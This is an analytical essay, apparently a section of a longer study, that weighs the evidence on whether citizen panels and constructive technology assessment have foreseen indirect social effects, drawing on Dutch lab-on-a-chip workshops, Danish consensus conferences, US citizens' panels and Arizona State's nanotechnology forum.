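He first sent participants information about the project. He then interviewed each of them for one to two hours, helping them build a scenario that covered technical, economic, political and cultural aspects and the links between them. The interviews produced 54 scenarios. Fifty people then each attended one of four afternoon workshops, in groups of twelve or thirteen.

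Two of the workshops were for insiders, mainly scientists and companies. The two mixed workshops had fewer scientists and companies, and also included health professionals, policy makers, a health insurer, a venture capitalist and people from patient-oriented institutions. Van Merkerk also varied how the groups used the scenarios. In one insider and one mixed workshop, participants presented their own scenarios for discussion. In the other two, the group voted on which issues to discuss from a list of the points on which the scenarios differed most.

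All four groups then proposed applications and scored their favourites from zero to ten for feasibility and desirability. One mixed group thought of more than fifty applications in ten minutes.

Enthusiasm from a workshop often fades once people return to work, so van Merkerk waited two months before interviewing all the participants by telephone. He asked whether they would now change their scenarios, whom they took into account in their work, and what they had done differently.

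| Effect two months later | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Would change their scenario, at least in details | 85% |
| Took more parties or more aspects into account | 75% |
| Told colleagues a different story about the technology | more than 70% |
| Thought differently about whom to collaborate with | about 50% |
| Started something new | almost none |
| Took longer-term developments into account when changing their scenario | almost none |

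Straight after the workshops, 98% of participants wanted some follow-up and more than 70% expected their work to change. One scientist planned new research proposals on the train home but had written none of them. Van Merkerk suggests that action may come later, when a current project ends and people have a real choice to make. That is plausible, but interviews after two months cannot confirm it. He also points out that each participant spent only about a day on the project.

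The last row of the table is van Merkerk's measure of anticipation. It is narrow because it records only what the workshop added, so it would miss anyone who had already thought carefully about the distant future in the first interview. He found only a few statements that qualified. In his example, a participant now expected applications to reach the market disappointingly slowly, which is a forecast about sales and not about indirect social effects.

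The more impressive figures also call for some caution because Van Merkerk was evaluating a method he had designed, relied on what participants told him, and had no comparison group. People in a growing field learn a good deal in two months even without a workshop. He tried to allow for this by repeatedly asking participants whether a change came from the workshop and requesting examples.

Albert van den Berg, a professor of lab-on-a-chip technology who had taken part in the workshops, reported a more concrete result by telephone in 2007. A company from his research group was now in contact with a health insurer. Van Merkerk does not count this as a direct effect of the workshops, partly because he himself had later helped to develop the relationship.

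### Did a wider group see more?

The mixed workshops did somewhat better. About 60% of their participants changed their attitude to collaboration, compared with 40% in the insider workshop where participants voted on issues and 25% in the one where they discussed scenarios presented to them. With a dozen people in each workshop, the gap between 60% and 25% is about four people.

The insider workshop with presented scenarios had the weakest results overall. Only about 40% of its participants took more parties or aspects into account afterwards, which implies that nearly 90% did in the other three workshops. Participants had spent a third of that workshop in a dispute, in which one side argued that complex chips would revolutionise health care and the other that nobody needed them. Van Merkerk thinks that presenting a scenario makes such disputes more likely, because the presenter has a position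 to defend. But he ran each design only once, so two stubborn participants might explain the result equally well.

The transcripts give better evidence than the percentages. When insiders wondered what health insurers would do, they spent a long time guessing and then drifted off the subject. In one mixed workshop, someone asked the insurer in the room a similar question and got an answer. In the other, a health professional explained that bedside tests could save hospital staff the wait for laboratory results after drawing blood. Two months later, two participants mentioned this as something they had learned.

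These exchanges support part of Sclove's argument that people outside the laboratory bring knowledge that experts lack. But the people who supplied this knowledge were professionals with experience of hospitals and insurance, so the workshops provide little evidence about ordinary citizens. Nobody attended as a patient or consumer, and other participants spoke for these groups. A healthy engineer may not know what it is like to test one's own blood every morning, even though, as Van Merkerk remarks, everybody is potentially a consumer.

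A wider group can also examine some claims less closely. The insiders argued at length about whether particular chips would work, but in the mixed workshops, scientists assured the others that the technology was not the problem, and the group moved on. Van Merkerk suspects that the same scientists would have been more careful in their own laboratories.

In a vote especially relevant to diffuse harm, the mixed group that selected its own topics cast none of its 36 votes for "Privacy and availability of genetic data", one of the ten issues it could choose from. The future market for the chips received eight votes, and the desirability of self-testing received five.

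The issue was on the list because the scenarios had differed on it, so the method had identified a possible diffuse harm. The participants then chose to spend the afternoon on other issues. Each had only three votes, and some may have cared about privacy but ranked other issues higher. But the vote illustrates a general difficulty with letting a group set its own agenda. Every company in the room had a reason to discuss the market, while a leak of genetic data would hurt many people who were not there, each perhaps only slightly.

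### What NanoNed achieved

Van Merkerk's project belonged to NanoNed, a consortium of eight Dutch research institutes working on nanotechnology. The nanotechnologists themselves included technology assessment in the programme, and about 1% of the budget went to fitting the new technology into society. The programme produced tools and approaches that help researchers and companies reflect on how technology and society shape each other, which its leaders count as an achievement.

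In 2007 van Merkerk feared that this work would stop when the consortium's funding ended. It continued in a successor programme, NanoNextNL, which began in 2011 and required its participants to consider risks and social aspects. Doctoral students in technical subjects had little time for such questions, so staff made a toolbox to help them.

Keeping assessors inside a laboratory programme for that long is an accomplishment. But its leaders claim that it improved reflection, and a reviewer would need a dated list of the effects its assessors named to credit it with foresight.

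### A scenario compared with events

Few published studies compare a constructive assessment's scenarios with later events. One of them concerns MammaPrint, a test that measures the activity of 70 genes in a breast tumour and helps doctors decide which patients need chemotherapy. In 2004, before the test came into use in Dutch hospitals, researchers wrote a scenario of the course they expected, with several "what if" deviations. *Constructive Technology Assessment (CTA) as a tool in Coverage with Evidence Development* (Retèl, Bueno-de-Mesquita and colleagues, 2009) reports that one of these deviations, a dispute among physicians about the test's validity, proved realistic.

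This was not a difficult forecast, since physicians argue about the validity of many new tests. The dispute may also have begun before the scenario was written. The main papers on the 70 genes appeared in 2002, and the researchers later recalled that many opinion leaders had been sceptical from the first publications. If so, the scenario's writers noticed the dispute early, which is useful, but did not foresee it. Nor can a hit rate or precision be calculated from a single success picked out afterwards.

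In the same project, 77 women completed questionnaires. Women whom the gene test put at high risk, including those whom the ordinary clinical assessment had classed as low risk, had significantly more negative feelings about their results than women whom the gene test put at low risk. Hospitals can use this finding to prepare doctors to explain conflicting results while the test is still spreading.

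A second round of scenarios is specific enough to check against later events. *Scenario drafting to anticipate future developments in technology assessment* (Retèl, Joore and colleagues, 2012) describes a workshop at which 80 specialists voted on whether each of ten possible developments was likely within ten years. All of them thought it likely that some doctors would wait for the results of a large trial before using the test. Ninety per cent thought it likely that the test would reach full uptake in their country, and 60% that a rival test would win the competition.

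The percentages show how many specialists thought an event likely, not how probable the event was. If every specialist believed that an event had a 60% chance, all of them would vote "likely" and the result would be 100%. If the same people voted on both questions, at least half of them expected both full uptake and a rival that would take some of the market. Both could happen within ten years, one after the other, but a hospital planning its budget would not know which to prepare for.

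The researchers used the most likely developments to derive figures for a cost model. They assumed that the share of eligible Dutch patients who received the test would rise from 3% in 2005 to 50% in 2010 and 92% in 2020. Depending on the scenario, the test's cost in 2010 for each additional year of life in full health ranged from €26,145 to €1.9 million. The researchers' threshold for good value was €30,000. Uptake influenced the result more than anything else they varied, so whether the test looked worth buying depended heavily on their forecast of how many people would use it. Anyone with the Dutch hospital figures for 2010 and 2020 could now check that forecast.

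We would still learn little about second-order effects from such a check, because all ten developments concern the test's technical improvement, spread, rivals or regulation. They leave out possible effects such as women with high-risk results finding it harder to get life insurance, or doctors becoming worse at judging tumours without the test. The voters were surgeons, oncologists, pathologists and radiotherapists, who had good reason to think about adoption first.

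More comparisons are needed to tell whether socio-technical scenarios foresee indirect effects better than an informed person thinking alone. Practitioners have had little pressure to find out, because they consider a scenario useful if it improves a discussion, whether or not it comes true. That standard is reasonable for a workshop but too weak for a regulator who has to decide which possible harms to measure, because a scenario could meet it by improving a discussion of the wrong effects.

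### Participation without power

Critics of constructive assessment argue that inviting more people does not by itself broaden a debate. Participants differ in how well they speak and argue, so a citizen may take part and still have little influence on the group's conclusions. Economic and political structures also limit what any group can change. For example, a company that has already invested in a factory can listen to objections and proceed anyway.

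Schot partly concedes the point. He writes that the approach's advocates have not made democracy a prominent goal, although he expects broader design to be more democratic in practice. He regards criteria for democratic participation as a complement to his own. He also shows an awareness of power, citing the observation that companies and governments generally disregard social equity and citizen participation once they start dealing with sustainable development.

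Van Merkerk's workshops dealt with unequal speaking skills more directly. Participants typed their suggestions at computers at the same time and had equal numbers of votes, so a shy person had as much chance as a confident one of putting an issue on the screen. Discussion was harder to equalise. One participant from outside medicine and technology found the workshop useful but struggled to join in because the topics were so far from their daily work. Van Merkerk concludes that organisers can't keep making a group larger and more varied without harming the conversation.

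Equal votes also don't help people who are absent, as the vote on genetic privacy shows. The criticism is therefore strongest for diffuse harms, whose victims rarely have an organisation to represent them. Van Merkerk suggests that governments use constructive assessment to give a say to people who tend to be excluded. An organiser could help by reserving part of the afternoon for an issue chosen by the people who would be harmed.

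Even a well-represented group needs someone to act on its views. Constructive assessment relies on developers to change their designs voluntarily. They may do so when the change also helps them sell the product, as with a chip that saves hospital staff time. Protecting genetic data might only add to the cost, in which case persuasion is unlikely to be enough unless a law or a buyer requires that protection.

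### Which kind of anticipation the record supports

The Dutch evidence modestly supports the claim that constructive assessment prepares people. After a day of assessment, many specialists thought about a wider range of people, and some said they had changed their strategy. Van Merkerk's interviews contain almost no sign that designs or projects also changed. The support for noticing effects early comes from the breast cancer project, where surveys during the test's introduction found the effect on patients.

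The uptake figures for the gene test come closest to a forecast that can be scored, though they concern sales more than society. The evidence that participants can name possible effects is stronger but incomplete. Their scenarios brought up genetic privacy, and mixed groups raised matters that insiders had missed, but a few examples cannot show what share of the important effects participants named.

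Van Merkerk's 54 scenarios could help to settle this. Each is dated and describes how one person expected the field to look in 2010. Contributors include scientists, companies, health professionals and insurers. Reviewers could draw up a separate list of what lab-on-a-chip tests had changed in health care by then, and count how many of those changes each group had named.

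## Citizen panels on technology in Denmark and the United States

Van Merkerk's workshops included an insurer and several health professionals, but nobody attended simply as a member of the public. In a Danish consensus conference, members of the public write the conclusions. Sclove lists 24 such conferences that the Danish Board of Technology held between 1987 and 2005, on subjects from gene therapy to telecommuting. Organisers in at least 16 other countries have adapted the format.

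### From newspaper advertisement to verdict

The board chose subjects that parliament would soon have to consider. It preferred topics broader than the toxicity of one chemical but narrower than a national environmental strategy. It then appointed a steering committee, which might include an academic scientist, an industry researcher, a trade unionist and someone from a public interest group.

To find citizens, the board advertised in newspapers or wrote to a random sample of 2,000 people. Applicants sent in a page about their background and reasons for applying. Staff chose about 15 of the 100 to 200 applicants to form a panel that roughly reflected the Danish population and knew little about the subject. The panels included factory workers, refuse collectors and university graduates, but only people motivated enough to apply could be chosen.

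The panel met for two weekends before the conference. At the first, members discussed a background paper and began drafting questions. The board looked for experts who could answer them. According to Blok (2007), in *Experts on public trial*, the citizens chose from a list of suggested experts. The panel refined its questions at the second weekend, and the experts then prepared answers in plain language.

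The consensus conference lasted four days and took place in the parliament building. On the first day, each expert spoke for 20 to 30 minutes and took questions. On the second day, the citizens cross-examined the experts, then began writing their report without them. They continued through the third day, with secretarial help but full control over the content. On the last day, the experts could correct factual errors but could not dispute the conclusions. The citizens then presented their report, usually 15 to 30 pages long, at a press conference. The conclusions also went to parliament, as Marris and Joly note in *Between Consensus and Citizens* (1999). Despite the name, the panel did not have to agree on everything, and many reports recorded disagreements.

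In May 2003, Blok attended a conference on environmental economics, which puts a monetary value on nature. Other experts challenged the economists in front of the citizens. The economists defended themselves poorly because, Blok believes, they had not reflected on the values built into their methods. Blok suggests thinking of such events as "expert dissent conferences". Open disagreement helps assessors see which forecasts are least secure.

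The citizens deliberated in private, however, and Blok found that no record of their discussions existed. A reviewer can compare an original warning in a panel's report with what the experts said in public, but can't tell which citizen thought of it or what experience prompted it. That makes it hard to test Sclove's claim that citizens contribute knowledge from daily life.

### Influence on the Danish parliament

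Joss (1998), in *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment*, surveyed members of the Danish parliament by post, interviewed some of them at length and reported a poll of the public. Guston explains in *Evaluating the Impact of the First U.S. Citizens' Panel* (1998) that the study covered thirteen past conferences. Joss asked whether the citizens' reports had led to laws or guidelines, and whether politicians had found them useful in party discussions and parliamentary debates.

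According to Sclove, the politicians were generally appreciative, and several eagerly took conference reports from their office shelves to show Joss. By 1995 about 35% of Danes were familiar with the procedure. Joss concluded that citizen participation can help a parliament assess technology but can't replace the parliament's own assessment, and that it probably works better where civil society is strong.

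Sclove credits the conferences of the late 1980s with influencing the Danish parliament to limit genetic screening by employers and insurers, exclude genetically modified animals from the first national biotechnology programme, and ban the irradiation of all foods except dry spices.

This evidence shows that the panels had influence, but not that they were right. Rules on food irradiation were among the four real false alarms in the study that Hansen and Tickner described. If that verdict also applies to the Danish ban, the citizens helped bring about a needless regulation. They may have had other reasons for opposing irradiation, such as a wish for fresh food, but a survey of politicians could not show whether their fears were justified. The limits on genetic screening are also hard to evaluate, because if Danish employers do not screen applicants' genes, the law may have stopped them or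 they may never have wanted to.

Novo Nordisk, a Danish biotechnology company, reconsidered its research strategy in the early 1990s after a panel deplored designing animals to suit industrial farming but endorsed genetic engineering to treat incurable diseases. This would be an example of a panel steering a technology, but Sclove heard about it from the director of the board that ran the conferences, who had an interest in their success.

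Horst and Irwin (2010), in *Nations at ease with radical knowledge*, object to judging citizen panels only by their effect on policy. They see the search for consensus as part of how Danes have built a nation, which may also explain why the format had less political weight elsewhere. They quote the sociologist Brian Wynne, who, like Wilsdon, denies that early public engagement is about predicting impacts. Wynne wants citizens to question the social assumptions in scientific knowledge. Sclove makes a stronger claim for lay panels, which needs evidence that the panels identify effects.

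### Fifteen citizens consider the internet

In April 1997, fifteen people from the Boston area formed the first American panel of this kind, on "Telecommunications and the Future of Democracy". The panel is a useful precedent for AI because the internet was already in use but most of its social effects were still to come.

Student volunteers recruited nine of the fifteen panel members by telephoning about 1,000 random numbers. The organisers found the other six through posters and community groups to make the panel more varied. Six members had no experience of computers. The project cost about $64,000, which left no money to keep the sixteen expert speakers for the full conference. The citizens therefore could not cross-examine them together, as a Danish panel would have done.

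The citizens chose to discuss universal access to the internet, lifelong education, rules on content and standards, and how policy is made. Their four-page statement called for online privacy to be protected, for communities to be involved in telecommunications policy, and for high-tech companies to give a share of their earnings to communities and non-profit organisations. They also supported connecting schools and teaching all children to use computers.

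The panelists' concern about privacy was well founded, since companies went on to collect personal data on a scale that few users understood. But the Institute for the Future had already described the same danger in 1982. *Privacy, Access and Equity, Democracy, and Networked Interactive Media* (Greenbaum and Ticoll, 1997), an industry paper from the same year as the panel, covered much the same ground, as its title shows. The panel gave the concern public backing but added nothing to what specialists had already foreseen.

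The citizens were partly right about access. Most Americans got online as prices fell and phones took over from desktop computers, but poorer households still tend to have worse connections. The panel's distrust of corporate power also looks justified now that a few companies dominate search, social media and online shopping. But it was too general to deserve much credit as a forecast, because people could have said the same about railways or oil.

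The panel supported computers in schools after hearing three similar, optimistic presentations and no critic. One member of the steering committee listened to the same experts and concluded that there was no evidence that computers improved learning. The panel, in his words, "joined the rush to hardwire every school". Sclove acknowledges that lay panels often stay within the range of views that experts present to them. Several panelists had daily experience of children's schooling, or had at least been to school themselves, but that did not make up for the one-sided presentations.

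Guston mentions no warning that the internet would take advertising income from local newspapers, that software would choose what news people saw, or that people would spend hours a day on social media. The statement may have covered matters he left out. Still, the first two effects bear directly on the future of democracy, and researchers had written about personalised news and information gatekeepers fifteen years earlier. Much of the panel's agenda concerned people who might lack internet access, but many of the internet's later harms arose because almost everyone used it.

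The comparison with the 1982 study is unfair in one respect, because the Institute for the Future's researchers wrote a book, while the citizens wrote four pages in two days. Five of the fourteen people Guston's team interviewed were not satisfied with the statement, and one recalled rushing at the end. An organiser who wants a panel to trace indirect effects would have to give it more time to do so.

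### Who learned from the 1997 panel?

Guston, who later proposed real-time assessment with Sarewitz, evaluated the panel with his graduate students. Seven to nine months after the panel, they interviewed 37 people, including 14 of the 15 citizens and nearly all the experts.

Nobody could name a law, budget or regulation that the panel had changed. Congress had passed a major telecommunications act in 1996, and the decisions still pending were much more detailed than the panel's statement. The citizens had heard about these decisions but chose to discuss broader questions. Edward Markey, the congressman whose district hosted the event, said he hoped others would repeat the process, according to the Co-Intelligence Institute's *Ordinary Folks Recommend Good Policy*. But two of his staff told Guston's team that the report had come at the wrong time to be useful. The report also had no official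 sponsor in Congress, whereas the Danish reports came from parliament's own technology board.

Twelve of the fourteen citizens said they had a different or better understanding of the technological issues facing the country, and ten had since advised relatives, friends or neighbours about them. Only four felt more able to influence public decisions.

The experts' answers bear more directly on foresight, because if citizens supply knowledge that specialists lack, the specialists should learn something about the subject. Guston's team interviewed twenty experts, organisers and committee members, and only three reported learning anything about telecommunications. One said that the citizens "didn't come up with anything new". Eleven had learned something about public participation, mostly that ordinary people can reason well about a technical subject. One expert did learn to think more clearly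 about her customers.

This is weak evidence against Sclove's claim, because the experts spent little time with the citizens and many left early. Supporters of the panel had also shaped it. Sclove initiated it, sat on its steering committee and testified as an expert, and the organisers sent potential members an article he had written about consensus conferences. Guston was more independent, though he attended the public sessions and hoped future panels would do better.

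### What Sclove thinks experts overlook

Sclove argues that expert assessors miss effects on people who do not use a technology, such as cyclists frightened off the road by cars. Power mowers can have a similar effect in a suburb. A man decides against buying one because he dislikes the noise, but several neighbours buy them. Since he now has to listen to mowers anyway, he buys one too. Each purchase makes sense to the buyer, but together the mowers ruin a peaceful street in a way that nobody can blame on any one of them.

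Sclove also thinks that experts study technologies one at a time and so miss their combined effects. Window screens, private cars, air conditioning and streets without pavements made it easier for Americans to avoid their neighbours. He found that only one of the 41 studies and reports the Office of Technology Assessment published in 1994 examined in reasonable depth how different kinds of technology interact.

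The effects on democratic life can be even less obvious. In the late nineteenth century, dirty drinking water spread typhoid in American cities. State governments created regional authorities to manage water and sewage, and public health improved dramatically. But decisions moved from town councils, where workers could be heard, to distant authorities that mainly the wealthy could influence. According to Sclove, towns could have had clean water without giving up local control.

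These are good examples of second-order effects, and the mower and neighbour examples also involve diffuse harms. But Sclove and other scholars identified them, so experts can notice such effects when they look for them. Sclove argues that representatives of organised groups would miss them, and imagines a committee studying air conditioning and suburban streets. The union representative asks about wages, the consumer representative about prices and the environmentalist about pollution, but nobody asks whether neighbours will stop talking to each other. That seems likely, but the committee is imaginary, and Sclove does not describe a real citizen panel that considered the same subject and did ask.

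Elsewhere he writes, more cautiously, that lay participation usually broadens the social and ethical discussion but does not ensure that a panel considers the full range of indirect effects. Panels will consider several technologies together only if the organisers ask them to.

In 2002, seventy residents of Lowell, Massachusetts, including officials and technical experts, attended a workshop to compare imagined futures for a greener city that combined changes in energy, transport, food and waste. The organisers gave each person one or two questions to apply to every technology in a future, such as whether it would affect how often people dealt with each other or how easily they could form groups. Everyone also had to consider what would go wrong if the plan succeeded completely. A panel on AI writing assistants could use that last question to consider what happens once every applicant has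 one.

### Lay reports beside expert reports

Sclove tested his argument by comparing expert and lay reports on the same subject. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment published a 218-page study of research to map human genes. The study had an 11-page chapter on social and ethical issues, but its summary left out the substance of that chapter. The following year, a Danish lay panel began its report with those issues. Its members feared that ever earlier testing would encourage people to expect perfect children, and that parents might one day seek abortions because a fetus was colour-blind or left-handed. Fourteen of the fifteen members asked for a law against screening for such traits in most circumstances.

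The citizens took a possible change in attitudes more seriously than the experts did and described how it might happen. Their record as forecasters is mixed. Prenatal screening has become routine, but abortion for colour-blindness or left-handedness has not. Their broader fear was that people would come to see one another differently, which nobody can check without first agreeing on how to measure it.

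The other comparison concerns biomonitoring, the measurement of industrial chemicals in people's bodies. In 2006 an expert committee of the US National Research Council and a panel of fifteen Boston residents both reported on it. The experts often recommended further research on the ethical questions. The residents, who included a truck driver and an employee of a youth detention centre, proposed requiring a person's written consent before anyone could pass their results to employers or insurers as part of a medical history. Sclove believes that experts had not suggested this before.

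That proposal implies that people could lose a job or an insurance policy because of results collected for public health. An assessment should find indirect effects like this, and such a specific warning is far more useful than "privacy problems". The residents also hoped that the data would encourage companies to develop safer chemicals, another idea that experts had apparently not put forward.

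Sclove chose and judged both comparisons himself, and he admits that his reading is partly subjective. The comparisons support his view that citizens speak more readily about values and unequal power than experts do, and they include at least one apparently original warning. But two pairs of reports can't show how often citizens name effects that experts miss, or how often the reverse happens. The Danish reports would allow a larger test. For example, the 1997 panel on telecommuting wrote more than twenty years before millions of people began working from home, so a reviewer could now compare its expectations with what happened and with expert forecasts from the same period.

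Sclove's best example of lay people noticing an indirect effect comes from an inquiry rather than a panel. In the 1970s the Canadian judge Thomas Berger examined a proposed gas pipeline across the northern wilderness. His staff travelled to 35 remote settlements and recorded testimony from nearly 1,000 Inuit and Indian residents. The experts tended to treat the pipeline as a single project, but residents and other non-experts insisted that it would probably bring further industrial development. Hunters also contributed to highly technical discussions about sea ice and oil spills.

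The government rejected the original route, partly because of the inquiry, so nobody can check whether the residents were right about it. Their advantage came from long experience with the land and hunting on it, which a random sample of Canadians would have lacked. Someone assessing AI in hiring might therefore learn more from people who have spent months applying for jobs, or from staff who read the applications, than from fifteen people chosen to match the census.

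### A forum with a client

American organisers ran larger exercises after 1997, including the National Citizens' Technology Forum of 2008, but most had no link to a government body that could use the results. Sclove helped to plan what became the Expert and Citizen Assessment of Science and Technology (ECAST) network, a group of universities, science museums and policy institutes that would seek such links.

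The network's first independent project was for NASA, the US space agency. In 2014 it brought together 186 people at two sites to discuss the agency's Asteroid Initiative, which included work on finding asteroids that might hit the Earth. *Designing Participatory Technology Assessments* (Kaplan, Farooque and colleagues, 2021) describes the method that the network developed through this and later projects. The organisers decide how to frame the problem, citizens deliberate, and the organisers then analyse the results and take them to the decision-makers.

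NASA's sponsorship gave the forum an official audience, which the Boston panel had lacked. The project also led to work with the Department of Energy and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). In the NOAA project, 489 people discussed how communities could prepare for a changing climate. By 2021 the network had held 40 deliberations with about 2,100 participants. Kaplan and colleagues helped build the network, so their favourable account is not an independent evaluation.

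A client can also narrow what citizens consider. The Boston panel could set its own agenda, and it produced a statement that no official needed. An agency that pays for a forum will usually want advice on a decision it is about to make, so effects outside its responsibilities may never come up. NASA, which had good reason to ask the public about asteroids, would have had little reason to ask how a technology might change friendship or hiring.

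An agency can also abandon deliberations it had planned. The network had designed and scheduled five on nuclear waste for the Department of Energy, but the project ended after a new president took office, before any citizens had met.

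## Real-time technology assessment of nanotechnology at Arizona State University

Real-time technology assessment involves citizens while scientists are still choosing what to study, much earlier than NASA did when it consulted them on a decision it had to make. Three years after Guston and Sarewitz proposed the method, the US National Science Foundation funded Arizona State University to try it on nanotechnology.

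### Four kinds of research at once

The approach combines four kinds of research that social scientists already knew how to do separately. One is the historical case study, which gives assessors a first idea of how people might respond. Guston and Sarewitz's example is artificial cells, which might one day deliver drugs or clean up pollution. An assessor could compare them with artificial organs, or with genetically modified organisms, which the public received differently in medicine and in farming. These comparisons lead to different expectations, so the quality of the assessment depends heavily on choosing a good one, as Ogburn's comparison of aircraft with cars showed.

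Assessors also map the research. They search publications to find out who is working on what, interview scientists, and present the maps at conferences so that scientists can correct them. An up-to-date map can show assessors which laboratories to approach while research plans can still change.

"Communication and early warning" means following media coverage and surveying the public's knowledge, hopes and fears. Guston and Sarewitz imagine tiny crystals with pores that trap pollutants in the air. People might welcome cleaner air but worry about breathing in the crystals, and researchers would learn this from a survey before they had committed themselves. The method mainly warns of public opposition. It is less useful for diffuse harms, because a survey picks up only concerns people already have.

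The last component, assessment and choice, draws on the other three. Assessors write scenarios, ask scientists and lay people to revise them, and track whether the research changes. Unlike constructive assessment, real-time assessment does not include small trials of new products, so assessors cannot use them to discover unexpected responses.

### How a scenario is meant to change

Guston and Sarewitz describe an ideal sequence, illustrated here with the air-cleaning crystals. Assessors visit a laboratory and write a scenario, S, in which cities release the crystals and the air improves. The scientists discuss it with members of the public, who ask what the crystals will do to their lungs. Together they might write two alternatives: S′, in which the crystals are too large to inhale deeply, and S″, in which they stay inside factory chimneys. The scientists discuss the alternatives with colleagues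 and may choose different experiments as a result, while the members of the public learn about the research. Both groups use interviews, online surveys or diaries to record what they did. Finally, the assessors document that S′ or S″ has come about instead of S.

The hypothesis is that such discussions will lead scientists to make decisions that increase the benefits of their research and reduce the harms. Because it concerns choices in the laboratory, it could be true even if every forecast failed. In the example, the original scenario is wrong because the discussion changed the scientists' decisions.

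The hypothesis is hard to test. If the crystals end up in chimneys, the discussion may be the reason, or chimneys may simply have been cheaper. An assessor would need diaries showing that somebody changed their mind, and preferably a similar laboratory without such a discussion for comparison. Scientists can also change only what they control. A chemist can make a larger crystal, but no choice of crystal would stop a city from relaxing its traffic limits because the air had become cleaner.

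### What the Center set up

The Center for Nanotechnology in Society (CNS-ASU) opened in October 2005 and worked with eight other universities. Its *Annual Report for the Period October 1, 2007 to September 30, 2008* lists its main achievements as databases of nanotechnology publications and patents, polls of the public and leading nanoscientists, the NanoFutures scenes that Selin described, a national citizens' forum, and work alongside laboratory scientists. Van Merkerk appears among the affiliated graduate researchers, so the Dutch and American work overlapped.

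The Center's stated aim was "anticipatory governance", meaning a society-wide capacity to manage new technologies while people still can. In 2002 Guston and Sarewitz had written that technology was too unpredictable for anticipatory governance, but by 2008 the term had changed its meaning. The Center used it for exploring plausible futures, engaging the public and bringing social scientists into research, none of which requires an accurate forecast.

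### Seventy-four citizens at six sites

In March 2008 the Center and North Carolina State University held the National Citizens' Technology Forum on human enhancement, the use of technology to give people abilities beyond the normal range, such as night vision or a better memory. The organisers concentrated on what combining nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and brain science might make possible. *National Citizens' Technology Forum* (Hamlett, Cobb and Guston, 2008) describes the design and results.

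The organisers adapted the Danish consensus conference to a much larger country. They recruited panels through newspapers and the internet in Atlanta, Berkeley, Durham in New Hampshire, Golden in Colorado, Madison in Wisconsin, and Tempe in Arizona. About 85 people began, and the 74 who finished received $500 each. Everyone first read a 61-page briefing. Each panel met for a weekend, joined the other five in nine two-hour online sessions, and met for a second weekend to write its own report. Five academics, including a philosopher and a specialist in brain implants, answered questions online. The organisers did not ask the six panels to agree with one another.

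The panelists roughly matched the country in age, sex and race, but they were better educated and further to the left. Of the panelists, 9% were Republicans, compared with 27% of Americans. The organisers meant to exclude people with a stake in the technology, but *Imagining Ordinary Citizens* (Powell, Colin and colleagues, 2010) found that 14 of those chosen had said they worked for a business involved with it.

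### More opinions and more caution

Before the forum, 82% of the panelists were at least somewhat certain that the benefits of enhancement would exceed the risks. Afterwards 66% were, a drop of about a dozen people.

*Creating informed public opinion* (Cobb, 2011) reports answers to a different question, which let people say they had no opinion. At first 55% had no opinion, 23% expected the benefits to outweigh the risks, and 6% expected the reverse. By the end only 3% had no opinion, 46% expected greater benefits, and 28% expected greater risks. So the 82% probably included many people who had hardly thought about the matter. Among those who gave an opinion on Cobb's question, the share expecting greater benefits fell slightly, from 51% to 47%, but the share expecting greater risks rose from 13% to 29%.

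Panelists also judged five imaginary products from the briefing. The rest had no clear view.

| Product | Support before | Support after | Oppose before | Oppose after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implants that detect disease early | 89% | 89% | 1% | 3% |
| Bionic eyes that magnify and zoom | 32% | 29% | 14% | 36% |
| Implants that feed information to the brain during sleep | 37% | 26% | 27% | 40% |
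| Drugs inside prisoners that prevent escape | 34% | 26% | 41% | 51% |
| Implants that link one person's brain to another's | 31% | 11% | 30% | 51% |

People evidently distinguished between preventing disease and improving on health. Cobb found little sign that they were just following the majority in their group. Average opinion on risks and benefits moved further in its original direction at only one of the six sites.

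It is less clear what did change their minds. The average score on a six-question test rose from about four correct answers to more than five, but test scores did not explain people's opinions. This may be because the test asked for definitions of words such as "transhumanist", a person who wants to use technology to overcome human limits. Cobb also doubts that the deliberation was needed, since a cheaper exercise might have informed people equally well.

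None of these figures measures foresight, because a panelist who became more cautious may have moved closer to the truth or further from it. The panels' written reports are better evidence because they name specific concerns.

### Twelve concerns, mostly general

Hamlett and colleagues counted how many of the six reports raised each concern or recommendation. The table's last column marks whether the same point could apply to most new technologies.

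| Sites | Concern or recommendation | Fits most technologies? |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Regulation may not be effective | Yes |
| 6 | Keep the public informed, including in schools | Yes |
| 5 | Make access fair | Yes |
| 5 | Put treating disease before enhancement, and give those affected a say in research | Partly |
| 5 | Monitor safety and set international standards | Yes |
| 5 | Invest public and private money to maximise the benefits | Yes |
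| 4 | Give ethicists a formal part in decisions | Yes |
| 4 | Protect privacy | Yes |
| 4 | Decide whether health insurers must pay for enhancements | No |
| 3 | Terrorists may obtain the technology, or armies find unexpected uses | Yes |
| 3 | Waste and toxic materials may harm the environment | Yes |
| 3 | Protect civil liberties and the right to refuse enhancement | Partly |

Nine of the twelve, including both unanimous ones, would suit almost any technology. Most are recommendations, so no later event could prove them wrong. The summary may have made them more general by condensing six reports into a dozen headings. A reviewer who wanted to score the forum should use the panels' own wording.

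The right to refuse is the most interesting entry for second-order effects. If enough people at a firm had implants that improved their memory, a colleague without one might fall behind and feel obliged to get one. Nobody would have forced the colleague, and it would be hard to say who was responsible. Sclove's example of the noisy mowers works the same way.

### What became of nanotechnology and enhancement

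Nanotechnology spread without much public notice. Manufacturers use it in sunscreens, coatings and computer chips, and the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 carry their genetic material in tiny particles of fat. Some panels had asked for a new regulatory agency, but Congress did not create one, and existing agencies dealt with the new materials.

Later regulatory and scientific decisions supported the concern of the three panels that worried about toxic materials. In 2014 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classed one type of carbon nanotube as possibly carcinogenic. In 2022 the European Union banned titanium dioxide as a food additive, after its food safety agency could no longer rule out that the particles, some of them nano-sized, damage DNA. Any such harms would be direct effects of the materials, so they could be diffuse but not second-order.

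Enhancement has mostly not arrived in the form the panelists considered. Surgeons implant devices in the brain to treat Parkinson's disease or to let paralysed people control a computer, but healthy people have not started buying chips to improve their memory. The fear that only the rich could afford such chips is therefore still untested.

Sport suggests how pressure to accept enhancement could arise. The Enhanced Games, a competition that allows performance-enhancing drugs, pays athletes "too well", according to an essay featured on The Hastings Center's *Enhancement* page. If the prizes are large enough, athletes who would rather not take drugs may feel unable to refuse. Three panels wanted to protect people from this kind of pressure, though they had implants in mind, and the pressure to use drugs in sport was already familiar in 2008.

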